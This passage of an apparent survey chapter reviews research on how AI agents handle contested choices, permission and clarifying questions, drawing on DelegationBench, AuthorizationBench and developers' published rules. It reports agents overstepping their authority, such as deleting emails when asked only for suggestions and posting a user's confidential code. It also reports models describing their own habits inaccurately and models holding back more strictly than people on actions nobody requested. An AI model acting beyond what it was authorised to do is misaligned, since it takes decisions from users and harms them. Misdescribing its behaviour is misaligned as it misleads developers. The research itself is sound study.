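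To test it, the researchers asked moderators of Discord and Reddit communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the juries. The labelers in the ordinary dataset were 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Thirteen moderators wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to the groups that the sample comments attacked. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Verdicts changed more often on comments that people disagreed about. Two random labelers gave different answers 46.4% of the time on comments whose verdict changed, and 37.2% on the others.

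That 13.6% probably overstates the effect of choosing the jury, because the jury system was also better than the standard classifier at predicting the dataset's ordinary combined labels, with an average error of 0.27 against 0.41. Some verdicts may have changed because the new model was more accurate rather than because the jury was different.

Choosing a jury doesn't guarantee a fair result. Gordon and colleagues say that a designer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and they recommend that organisations publish who is on their juries so that people can object. Their method reveals whose views the designer chose to count, but it doesn't give the designer the right to make that choice.

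Sorensen and colleagues extend the idea to language models and combine the jurors' ratings with the same family of formulas that Park and colleagues use. The designer therefore has to choose both the jurors and how much weight to give the worst-off. If the majority always wins, it can ignore everyone else. If the ratings are simply added up, a few fanatics with extreme ratings can dominate. Adding them also assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's, which is hard to check.

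A predicted jury would help the residents' association if its agent had to moderate hundreds of comments about the shelter, because nobody could hold a vote on each one. It is a poor substitute for asking people when they are few and easy to reach, as with the shared folder, where five colleagues saved files and the agent can find out who wrote each draft.

### Referring the matter to someone with authority

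The remaining position is that whoever is responsible should decide, regardless of how many people agree. The author of a draft may have the final say over it, or a company may have a rule about how long to keep client documents. An association's members may have to vote before anyone writes in its name. The agent then has to find the rule or the person, pass on the question with the relevant facts, and wait.

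Letting the organisation's decision-maker settle contested choices fits how organisations already resolve disputes, and it gives people who lose a decision somebody to complain to. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studies models that have to follow a particular organisation's way of making decisions, which it treats as a form of steerable pluralism. In one area, models that differed greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's reasoning were about equally accurate in their final decisions. An agent can therefore pass a test on routine cases while applying somebody else's values, and the difference may appear only in an unusual case. This is a reason to send contested choices to the decision-maker even if the agent has a good record.

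Deferring to authority also has weaknesses. The person in charge may be slow to answer or have an interest in the outcome, and an organisation's rules may not cover the interests of outsiders, such as the shelter's future residents. When nobody has clear authority, the agent can choose an action that doesn't settle the dispute, such as archiving the colleague's drafts or writing the association's letter without sending it.

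These positions suit different kinds of choice, so they don't always conflict. An agent can follow the chair's preference on a personal letter, present the main views in a briefing for members, report the results of a members' survey in their true proportions, and refer the official letter to a vote. It should choose between these approaches by asking who will bear the consequences and who has the right to accept them. The agent can't answer either question just by predicting that people would disagree, but such a prediction is a sign that the user's approval may not be enough.

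### The developers' published rules

AI companies have written their own answers into the documents they use to shape their models. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and says all its other guidance should be consistent with it.

Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation, has included more specific rules on politics. Fortune (2025) reported that the rules tell Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, use neutral terms, and be able to "pass the Ideological Turing Test". A model passes that test if it can state an opposing view so well that people who hold the view would accept the statement as their own. Following these rules is close to presenting the main views, except that the model also withholds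 its own opinion unless someone asks.

OpenAI's rules are closer to following the user within limits. Under the October 2026 Model Spec, the company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications inside them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Its five values include faithfulness to human intent and human agency, which Newsroom America describes as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". They also include care, which involves attention to the circumstances of everyone the work affects, so the user's wishes are not the only consideration. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI said at the time of an earlier version that it endorsed intellectual freedom "no matter how challenging or controversial a topic may be".

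It's unclear how much these documents help in hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new version is sound overall but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, point out that companies have had little independent guidance on writing such rules, and list eight open problems.

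The public doesn't fully agree with the rules either. OpenAI compared people's rankings of model responses with rankings that GPT-5 Thinking produced by applying the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A written rule makes an agent more predictable on such topics, but many of the people it affects would have chosen a different rule. The agent also can't use a general rule to determine whether the association's members have agreed to the letter about the shelter. It can learn that only from them or from someone entitled to speak for them.

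## When people would disagree about whether the agent may act

Suppose the user has said, "Yes, I want the old drafts gone." The agent has checked the version history and knows who wrote each draft and that no backup exists. It can still be unsure whether it may delete them now, because the user might want to see a list first or delete them personally. More facts about the files won't remove this doubt, because the agent still needs the user's permission to delete them.

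Agency law has long dealt with this problem among people. The American Law Institute defines an agent as someone who acts on another person's behalf and subject to that person's control. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for people, applies one duty from agency law, which is that an agent may take binding steps only within its authority and must ask before going further.

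An agent can break this duty without doing any damage. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe Emily asking an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent sends her a list, but it has already deleted some of the messages. They were all promotions, so she lost nothing by the loss calculation used earlier for the drafts. The agent still broke the duty, because she asked for suggestions and it made the decision for her.

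Ordinary software avoids this problem by listing what each account may do. An instruction like "clean up my inbox" contains no such list, and the agent usually has access to far more than the user had in mind.

### Scope, stakes, reversibility and visibility

*DelegationBench*, the set of 156 scenarios by Pochampally, varies four features that could affect whether an agent needs permission:

- Scope: whether the user requested this action or something narrower. "Tidy the folder" probably covers renaming files, but "tell me which files look out of date" doesn't.
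- Stakes: how costly a mistake would be. An old lunch rota matters less than the only record of a price promised to the client.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the action. A draft in the recycle bin can come back, but a permanently deleted one can't.
- Visibility: whether other people will see the result. Five colleagues will notice new file names in a shared folder, and nobody else will notice them in a private one.

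Scope is about what the user handed over to the agent. The other features affect how much the user would mind being left out of the decision. If an action is reversible, the user can still overrule the agent afterward. If other people see the result, they may act on it before the user can correct it.

Each scenario consists of an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The annotator or model chooses whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs of scenarios, 12 for each feature. The two scenarios in a pair are meant to differ only in that feature. In one scope pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting called Project Sync to 3 p.m. The user has either told it to do so or said, "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find."

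The other 60 scenarios are checks. For example, 12 leave out a fact the agent needs, and 24 combine alarming or mild wording with serious or trivial consequences. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times. Pochampally invented the scenarios, so they can't show how often such situations come up in real use.

### How far the annotators disagreed

Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios independently. They were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70, and each gave a different response on 7. Some of these disagreements were only about why the agent should hold back. The agreement figures for each pair of annotators imply that in 103 scenarios all three agreed on whether the agent should act, and in the other 53, about a third, they did not.

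The annotators' confidence poorly predicted whether others would agree with them. One annotator gave the highest confidence rating to 155 of the 156 answers, but chose the same response as each of the other two only about two-thirds of the time. A user who is certain that the agent should, or shouldn't, have gone ahead may not realise how many people would disagree.

The scope pairs produced the clearest contrast between people and models. The annotators cast 29 of 36 votes (80.6%) for acting when the user had requested the action, and 19 of 36 (52.8%) when the user had requested something narrower. The majority still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 scenarios where nobody had requested the action. The annotators differed in how much scope mattered to them, with individual drops of 8 to 58 percentage points, while the models' rates of acting fell by 78 to 100 points.

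Models almost always treated an unrequested action as not allowed, while the annotators were nearly evenly split. The annotators may have assumed that someone who asks about calendar conflicts would be glad to have them fixed. They were three students with a background in AI, too few and too alike to show what the public thinks, but their votes show that reasonable people can disagree about how much authority the same instruction gives an agent.

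The table shows how the share of scenarios where models chose to act changed when the feature changed in the direction that should call for more caution. It also shows the change in the share where most annotators chose to act.

| Feature | Change for the ten models (points) | Change in the annotators' majority (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | −78 to −100 | −8 |
| Stakes | 0 to −65 | −10 |
| Reversibility | −17 to −63 | −10 |
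| Visibility | −17 to +2 | 0 |

The annotators' figures are coarse, because each rests on 10 to 12 pairs and one changed label moves it by 8 to 10 points. The figures for stakes and visibility also could not vary much, because most annotators already wanted the agent to hold back in nine out of ten low-stakes scenarios, and to act in every visibility scenario, whoever would see the result. The zero for visibility is therefore not evidence that people don't care who sees what the agent does.

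The figures for stakes and reversibility have another weakness. Pochampally reviewed those 24 pairs and found that 13 also differed in something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without the flawed pairs, raising the stakes lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of acting by 12 points instead of 42, but lowered Claude Opus 4.8's by 100 instead of 65. Too few pairs remain to rank the models on how well they respond to stakes.

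### A keyword rule that agreed more often than eight models

Researchers often score a model by counting how often it agrees with the majority of annotators. Pochampally wrote a simple rule to show what this can miss. Under the rule, the agent asks for information if the scenario contains any of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact. Otherwise, it asks permission if any of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and acts if none does.

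The rule matched the annotators' majority label in 69.1% of the 149 scenarios that had one. The ten models scored between 50.6% and 73.4%, and eight of them scored lower than the rule. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, while the models responded in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of them. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so the comparison with the models isn't fair, but the rule's score shows that a high score is possible with a method that doesn't depend on whether an action is reversible or whether anyone requested it.

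In all six sets of scenarios that varied wording and consequences separately, the consequences changed the models' decisions at least as much as alarming wording did. In the set about code changes, serious consequences lowered the average rate of acting by 94 points, while alarming wording changed it by 6. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the annotators more than any other model, didn't change its rate of acting in any of the 12 pairs of scenarios that varied the stakes.

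A model that responds to more pairs isn't always better, because it can react to a difference that most people would consider unimportant. The annotators' votes moved in the expected direction in only 20 of the 48 pairs, fewer than for any model.

The form of the question also affected how often models acted. Pochampally presented 48 scenarios in five ways, including a reordered list of options, a shorter version and an open-ended question. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of acting changed by at most 4.2 points, while GPT-OSS-20B's changed by as much as 52.5 points. An evaluation that uses only one format can therefore make some models look cautious or reckless because of its wording.

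### Models ask less when they carry out the task

In these tests, the model judged a proposed action. In a further test, it received 48 of the scenarios as tasks and had to decide what to do, with 15 simulated tools and the option of asking the user a question. Every model asked less often than it had when judging proposed actions. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Agreement with annotators | Acted where most annotators would not | Held back where most would act | Chose to ask when judging | Asked when using tools |
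|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73% | 20% | 29% | 48% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72% | 25% | 24% | 40% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69% | 37% | 20% | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 40% | 21% | 23% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 55% | 19% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 59% | 26% | 10% | 0.4% |

A developer who chose a model by its agreement with the annotators would pick Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but that model asked less often than Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol when it used tools. The cause is unclear because the tool-use test changed several things at once. It hid the proposed action, made the model construct its own, changed the response format and never mentioned permission. Listing "ask permission" as an option may remind the model that permission matters, a reminder real users seldom give.

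When a model did ask, Pochampally replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action," and let it continue. Of 227 such continuations, 120 followed a simple request for permission, and the model then acted in 97.5% of these. The rate was lower when the model had offered alternatives (65%) or asked about timing (33%), since "yes" doesn't answer a question like "now or after the meeting?" An agent that needs permission should therefore ask for it in a separate question that a one-word reply can settle.

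### Models follow explicit rules almost perfectly

The models had no general difficulty with rules about permission. Pochampally gave three of them 96 cases with a written policy, such as one that lets the agent reschedule a meeting if every attendee is an employee, unless the meeting is in a protected time slot. Their accuracy was between 97.3% and 100%, with equal weight on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. They never attempted an action that needed approval. They were also correct at all 17 decision points adapted from a test with simulated shop customers.

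A separate study gave models from five families a standing policy, and they acted without the required approval in 2 of 600 trials. In another 268 trials the user refused permission, and no model took the refused action.

These cases were easy in that they included every relevant fact and the policy covered every possibility. But they suggest the problem is mainly ambiguous delegation. If the company in the folder example had a rule that agents may move old drafts to the recycle bin but need the author's approval for permanent deletion, an agent would probably follow it, and nobody would have to predict how people would vote.

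### What a two-to-one vote should mean

Where no such rule exists, the agent needs to know what to make of a divided vote. Suppose a share $q$ of all people would let it act. Three people chosen at random divide two to one with probability

$$3q(1-q)$$

Three randomly chosen annotators will split two to one 75% of the time when the public is evenly divided, and still 27% of the time when nine people in ten would let the agent act. A two-to-one split can therefore come from deep public disagreement or from one annotator with an unusual view.

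The annotators' majority answer may also differ from what most people would say. If every value of $q$ was equally likely beforehand, and two of the three annotators say "ask", there is a 31% chance that most people would let the agent act. If all three say "ask", the chance is 6%. Treating both labels as correct ignores this difference.

Scoring a model against the vote shares preserves it. The Brier score does this by measuring the squared difference between how often the model gives each response and how often the annotators gave it. One common version is

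$$\sum_j (f_j - v_j)^2$$

where $f_j$ is the model's share of response $j$ and $v_j$ is the annotators' share. Lower scores are better. If all three annotators would ask, a model that always acts gets the worst possible score, 2. If two would ask and one would act, it gets 0.89, while a model that always asks gets 0.22. Scoring against the majority would count the model's decision to act as equally wrong in both cases, although in the second case one person in three agreed with it.

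The two methods rank the ten models similarly overall, with some exceptions. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the majority more often than Qwen 3.6 27B did (65.5% against 58.7%), but Qwen had the better Brier score (0.455 against 0.546). Qwen was the least consistent model, giving the same answer all five times in only 53% of scenarios, compared with 94% for Opus. This inconsistency probably explains part of Qwen's better score, because varied answers are closer to those of a divided group.

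Choosing at random in proportion to public opinion is a bad way to decide whether to delete someone's files, as it was with the file names earlier, so developers shouldn't reward an agent for it. It's better to have the model predict what share of people would let it act, score that prediction against annotators' votes, and judge the decision separately by its consequences. Scoring the prediction would take more than three annotators. If the public is evenly split, the share measured from three votes has a standard error of 29 percentage points, compared with 9 points for thirty votes.

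An agent probably can't detect these splits from inconsistency in its own answers. Models gave the same answer all five times in 81% of the scenarios that divided the annotators two to one, and in 78% of the unanimous ones. Polling several models wouldn't have helped either, because their agreement with each other was 0.789 on the divided scenarios and 0.788 on the unanimous ones. So running a dozen models before an important decision, as suggested earlier, may not reveal that people disagree about whether the agent may act.

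If the agent knew that a third of people would object to its acting without permission, the right response would again depend on whether the user could undo the action. The agent could move the user's own drafts to the recycle bin and tell the user, but it should not delete them permanently. If two-thirds of people would ask first, the agent needs a strong reason to act without asking.

The seven scenarios without a majority may need different treatment. In five of them, at least one annotator wanted the agent to refuse. Some of these annotators may have objected to the action itself, in which case the user's approval wouldn't resolve their objection.

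A unanimous vote for acting is evidence of how people usually understand an instruction, but it isn't permission to act. This user may have meant something narrower, and strangers can't approve the deletion of a colleague's drafts, however many of them agree.

### How often agents exceed their authority

DelegationBench measures what models judge acceptable and what they do in short simulated tasks. AuthorizationBench, which Zhang and colleagues built, measures how often agents overstep in more realistic tasks. The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions the user did not authorise. In one task, a programmer asks an agent to find the cause of an error and consult a forum. The agent finds the cause, but also posts the programmer's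 confidential code on the forum.

The test environment never blocked the unauthorised action, and the agent could always finish the task without taking it. Four models, tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, took the unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in the same framework.

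Of the completed runs, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, so finishing the task did not show that the agent had stayed within its instructions. The rate of unauthorised actions barely changed with reasoning effort, from 19.3% at low effort to 19.1% at high effort. Malicious instructions planted in the environment caused fewer unauthorised actions than the ordinary pressures of a task (17.6% against 23.5% in 87 matched pairs).

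Agents also overstepped about as often when the action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Checking only for direct harm would miss every case like Emily's, and tasks without direct harm accounted for more than a third of the overstepping.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may not have caused the difference, because some tasks may both prompt a question and make overstepping less likely. The test also used a simulated user who always replied, knew exactly what was off limits, and refused any unauthorised action the agent proposed. Real users may be busy, or may agree without thinking.

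These results may seem to conflict with DelegationBench, where models were much stricter than people about unrequested actions. Part of the difference could be that models ask less often when they use tools. A model can correctly judge that an action is out of bounds and still take it during a task.

AuthorizationBench also assumes a fixed boundary for each task, taken from the original case. Two annotators reviewed 35 tasks and thought nearly all were well designed, but nobody measured how many users would have minded each action. More than half of the votes in DelegationBench were for acting beyond a narrower request, so some users would probably not mind some of the overstepping that Zhang and colleagues counted. But their test may also miss some overstepping, because it detects only the unauthorised actions listed for each task.

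### The developers' rules on irreversible actions

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user requests them. But it also lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the things that make Claude annoying and less useful. How much weight Claude should give a harm depends partly on how reversible it is, how many people it affects and whether they consented.

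In the constitution, Anthropic also holds actions that nobody requested to a higher standard than requested ones, and compares them to a financial adviser moving a client's money into bad investments without being told to. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug and Claude notices others, it should point them out but doesn't have to fix them.

In another passage, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the response that works best as a policy for all of them, which is close to predicting disagreement. Anthropic mainly discusses this for requests that a few people might misuse, but it also works for deciding whether an agent has permission to act. If 1,000 people told an agent to "tidy the folder", it could consider how many would be upset if it permanently deleted the drafts.

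Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that notices a company is overspending on software. The company would probably want a person to approve any cancellations.

OpenAI's rule on scope is stricter. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* says an agent must work within limits that it and the user both understand. These limits cover which goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. The agent may not exceed them even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. In a later article, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

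Within the limits, the agent should prefer actions that are easy to reverse. In one example, a user asks the agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI wants the agent to offer to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The user's request puts the deletion within scope, but the agent still pauses because a mistake would be hard to undo.

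OpenAI's strict rule would forbid many of the actions that the DelegationBench annotators would allow. Users who would have welcomed the extra help have to approve it first, which is a small inconvenience if nearly half of users would have objected. The inconvenience grows if the agent has to stop for every trivial step, and OpenAI warns that users would then get into the habit of approving everything.

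Both companies still leave a lot to the model's judgement, including what counts as severe, costly or necessary, and the annotators disagreed on these kinds of judgement. OpenAI suggests recording the limits in a structured form, with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and a deadline, which would settle some of these questions in advance. For the shared folder, the user could agree once that the agent may rename any file and put the user's own drafts in the recycle bin, but may not delete anything permanently or touch a colleague's drafts. The agent would then have an explicit rule to follow, and models handled cases with explicit rules almost perfectly.

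## Choosing between a question, a set of options and a stated assumption

An agent that has decided to involve its user still has to choose how. In an example from *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a parent wants to limit a child's tablet time automatically. Claude asks which device the child has, while GPT gives instructions for several devices without asking. An agent could also assume that the tablet is an iPad, say so, and give the steps.

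A question, a set of options and a stated assumption can all lead to the same instructions. But the parent has to answer the question before seeing anything useful, find the right instructions among the options, or notice if the agent assumed the wrong device.

### What each form demands of the user

| | Question | Options | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has to | Decide before seeing a result | Compare versions | Notice a mistake and correct it |
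| Length of the output | Long | Short, or samples of something long | Any, if it is easy to change |
| Plausible readings | Many | Two to five | One clearly likelier than the rest |
| Cost of producing a version | High | Low | Low enough to redo one |
| Screen or voice | Either | Screen | Either, if the assumption comes first |
| The user can put the preference into words | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

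The last row matters because people often don't know what they want until they see it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, describe a user who wants a personal essay with "maybe a unique tone". When asked what kind of tone, the user can't say. One draft is too emotional and the next too distant. The user realises only after several more exchanges that the essay should be restrained but still revealing.

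Kim and colleagues built a simulated user that can state a preference only after the assistant has named it or shown an example of it. When they prompted a small Llama model to help such users, it mostly asked questions that the users couldn't answer, and its score for uncovering preferences in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. A small Qwen model given the same prompt offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. These results are partly built in, since the researchers designed users who can't answer open questions. But 75 real people who did writing tasks were also more satisfied and finished sooner with a model trained to offer options and drafts.

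Offering options has drawbacks too, partly because people often don't act on them. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) describes 36 sessions with an interface that embedded questions and alternatives in its output. People acted on 139 of 330 prompts, though they generally preferred a proposed alternative to a mark that only signalled uncertainty. Options also influence what people end up wanting (*Social Media Feed Elicitation*, 2026). A user who sees two naming schemes may pick one and never think of a third that would have suited them better.

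Producing several finished versions is wasteful when each takes an hour. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes showing a rough draft instead, chosen according to what the agent is unsure about. For a literature review, the user could check the scope from a list of themes and the tone from one finished paragraph.

A list of options becomes harder to use as the number of possible interpretations grows. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to give up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. Asked for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", it can give one answer that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. The training also penalised extra interpretations of clear requests, since a plain answer is better than one buried among spurious alternatives. Saparina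 and Lapata suggest that a question may work better when there are more than five interpretations.

Working from an assumption takes the least effort from the user, but only if the agent states the assumption. Song and colleagues ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models more often left them out. If a travel plan doesn't state that it assumes a car, a user who relies on public transport might find out only after booking accommodation.

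Developers can't find out which kind of model they have by asking it. Fourteen of the models answered a questionnaire about their usual behaviour, and 62% of the answers described stating assumptions and carrying on. In the tasks, models did this 36% of the time on average.

### One policy for guessing, listing and asking

The best form can change from one moment to the next, because someone who likes lists at a desk can't read one while driving. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a single model to guess, list several answers or ask, depending on what each would cost at the time. With every request, the model receives a price $\alpha$ for asking a question and a price $\beta$ for each word of its final answer. Its reward is

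$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha\, n - \beta\, w$$

where $n$ is the number of questions and $w$ the number of words in the final answer. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the words of the answer that the user ends up with match the correct one.

To see how the penalties change the best choice, suppose a request has two readings. A single answer takes 5 words, a list of both takes 12, and asking always reveals the right reading. These numbers are invented, but the penalties are among those Berant and colleagues used.

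| Chance of the likelier reading | Price of a question | Price per word | Guess | Ask | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 0.7 | 46.5 | 76.5 | **91.6** |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 25 | **73** | 40 |
| 90% | 20 | 5 | **65** | 55 | 40 |

The model learned by self-play, which means that one copy of a language model talked to another:

1. A program picks one reading of an ambiguous question and reveals it only to the copy playing the user.
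2. The copy playing the assistant may ask one clarifying question. It then gives either one answer or a list, and the simulated user takes the part that fits the chosen reading.
3. The researchers run 192 conversations per question, drawing each price at random from three values.
4. For each pair of prices, they find the course of action with the highest average reward across all the readings, so that one lucky guess doesn't make guessing look good.
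5. They train the assistant on the best conversations that followed that course, and repeat the whole process twice more with the improved assistant.

Both copies started as Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Berant and colleagues tested the result on two kinds of questions. Some were trivia, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could mean the men's team or the women's. Others were about companies' financial tables, which only the assistant could see. The table gives the results for ambiguous questions, averaged over all the prices.

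| Policy | Reward, trivia | Accuracy, trivia | Reward, finance | Accuracy, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 1.3 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 52.3 |
| Always ask, then answer | −9.6 | 16.3 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
| Always list | −46.5 | 15.7 | −21.4 | 54.6 |
| Untrained model that knows the prices | −34.5 | 16.2 | 11.5 | 55.3 |
| The same, reasoning first | −20.1 | 16.4 | 33.0 | 50.0 |
| Trained by self-play | 6.6 | 19.9 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
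| Best course chosen in hindsight | 15.8 | 23.1 | 65.2 | 73.9 |

The trained model asked fewer questions as the penalty per question rose and gave fewer lists as the penalty per word rose, even at penalty levels not used in training. On trivia, the untrained model asked more questions as the penalty for them rose. Letting it reason before responding improved its reward, but its choices still didn't respond to the penalties. A developer therefore can't rely on writing "the user is busy" into a small model's prompt, though a leading 2026 model might respond more sensibly.

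Lists get very low scores mostly because of the penalty for length. The figures imply that the trivia lists averaged about 32 words. At the highest penalty, a list of that length loses 160 points, while a perfect answer earns only 100. Lists would score much better for a user who reads quickly.

The trained model also asked for clarification on 26% of the unambiguous trivia questions, compared with 40% of the ambiguous ones. This may be because asking carried no penalty in a third of the conversations. The simulated user always answered and never got bored. The researchers also supplied the penalties, whereas a deployed agent would have to infer them from its user's behavior.

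### Wording the question

Training improved both the questions and the choice of when to ask them. One financial table listed "Transition costs and project assets" under two categories of assets, and the user wanted to know in which year the figure was below 100 million. The untrained model asked what "less than 100 million" meant. The user replied "Under 100 million", and the model gave the wrong year. The trained model asked which category the user meant and gave the right year.

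A useful question gets different answers from users who want different things. An agent can test a question before asking it by imagining how a hundred users would answer. If it asks whether a folder should look good for the client, nearly all of them will say yes, including those who would be furious to lose the drafts in it.

Each question should cover one decision. If an agent asks, "Should I sort by date and delete the drafts?", a user who replies "yes" may have read only the first half. The choices should also be concrete, because "Do you want a thorough clean-up?" means different things to different people. Microsoft's *Disambiguate before acting*, a guideline for designers, recommends putting the likeliest option first when the options are many and varied, and keeping the same order when the options are fixed. It also warns against options that are too similar and suggests letting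 the user ask for others.

The user needs to know what each answer would lead to. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes an agent for long scientific projects whose questions include a description of each choice, a recommendation, and the facts behind the recommendation. The agent doesn't accept a reply just because it contains the name of a choice, which prevents it from mistaking "don't delete" for "delete".

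A default is what the agent will do if the user doesn't reply. For file names, this can be whatever most people would want. For anything that needs permission, the default has to be not to act. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across several devices, follows this rule by not treating a question that expires unanswered as approval. A "not sure" option is also useful, because a user who picks it shows the agent that their preference is weak and that it shouldn't base much on it.

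Good questions can make people less careful afterwards. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for tasks such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions, each with two options and a benefit and drawback of each option. These people felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39%.

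Users who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of responses with a mistake on a subject it had asked about, and 43% of responses with a mistake elsewhere. In one case, the user chose to install a lock without help. The response respected that choice but picked a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, when the user needed it within one. The users' extra trust was partly reasonable, because their answers did make the responses fit them better, and they also accepted more of the correct responses (76% against 61%). An agent should still take particular care to check its work on anything it has asked about, because the user may check that part less carefully.

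### Relevant questions that miss the deciding one

An agent can word every question well and still fail to ask the one that matters. Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Asking but Missing*, tested twelve models on 1,534 questions about data tables. Each model first listed the decisions it thought the request left open and asked about them. A second model, which could see the correct program, answered in plain language, and the first model then wrote its own program.

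In one case the request was, "Which school in Contra Costa has the highest number of test takers?" The model asked which column identified the county, how to break ties, which version of the school's name to show, and how to handle missing numbers. It received correct answers and followed them. But the table also contained summary rows with no school name. The model never asked whether to exclude them, so its program returned a blank instead of Dougherty Valley High.

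Asking improved all twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 72% to 82%, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 38% to 66%. The researchers traced each remaining failure of four models to the earliest step that went wrong. For every model, the most common cause was a decision the model hadn't asked about, which accounted for 39% to 72% of its failures. In these failures, 84% of the questions were relevant, but they covered only 75% of the decisions that the correct program depended on, and only 43% of those that the request gave no clue about.

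The models did better with a checklist of things to consider: which data the user meant, which records to include, how to do the calculation, what the result should contain, and what to do in unusual cases. GPT-5.4-mini reached 48% when it was simply told to ask about anything unclear, and 66% with the checklist. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 62% without questions, 65% with the simple instruction, and 75% with the checklist.

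Those gains are probably larger than an agent would get from a person, because the model answering the questions knew the correct program and every extra question revealed a little more of it. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking corrected 210 wrong results but also made 67 correct ones wrong. Some of the missed decisions didn't need a question, since a model that had looked at the rows without school names could have seen that they weren't schools.

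For the shared folder, an agent using the same checklist would consider which files the user meant, whose files to leave alone, how to build the names, what the user should see at the end, and what to do if two files would get the same name. Without a checklist, it might ask sensible questions about date formats and abbreviations but never ask about colleagues' drafts.

### When to ask

The right question can also come too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how fast an answer loses value as an agent works. The researchers ran four models more than 6,000 times in total on 84 tasks that were each missing a piece of information, though one model did only some of the tasks. They supplied the missing information without waiting for the model to ask, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format". The message came after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions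 that the task normally takes.

The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. The model lacked information about exactly what to produce ("goal"), which data to use ("input") or a rule ("constraint").

| Tasks and missing information | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
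| Short tool tasks, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Code repair, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Code repair, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Code repair, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On the short tasks, information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet and the models assumed a different format. When they learned the right format halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. At 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format. Information about inputs started with less value and lost it more gradually, partly because the models could find some of it by exploring.

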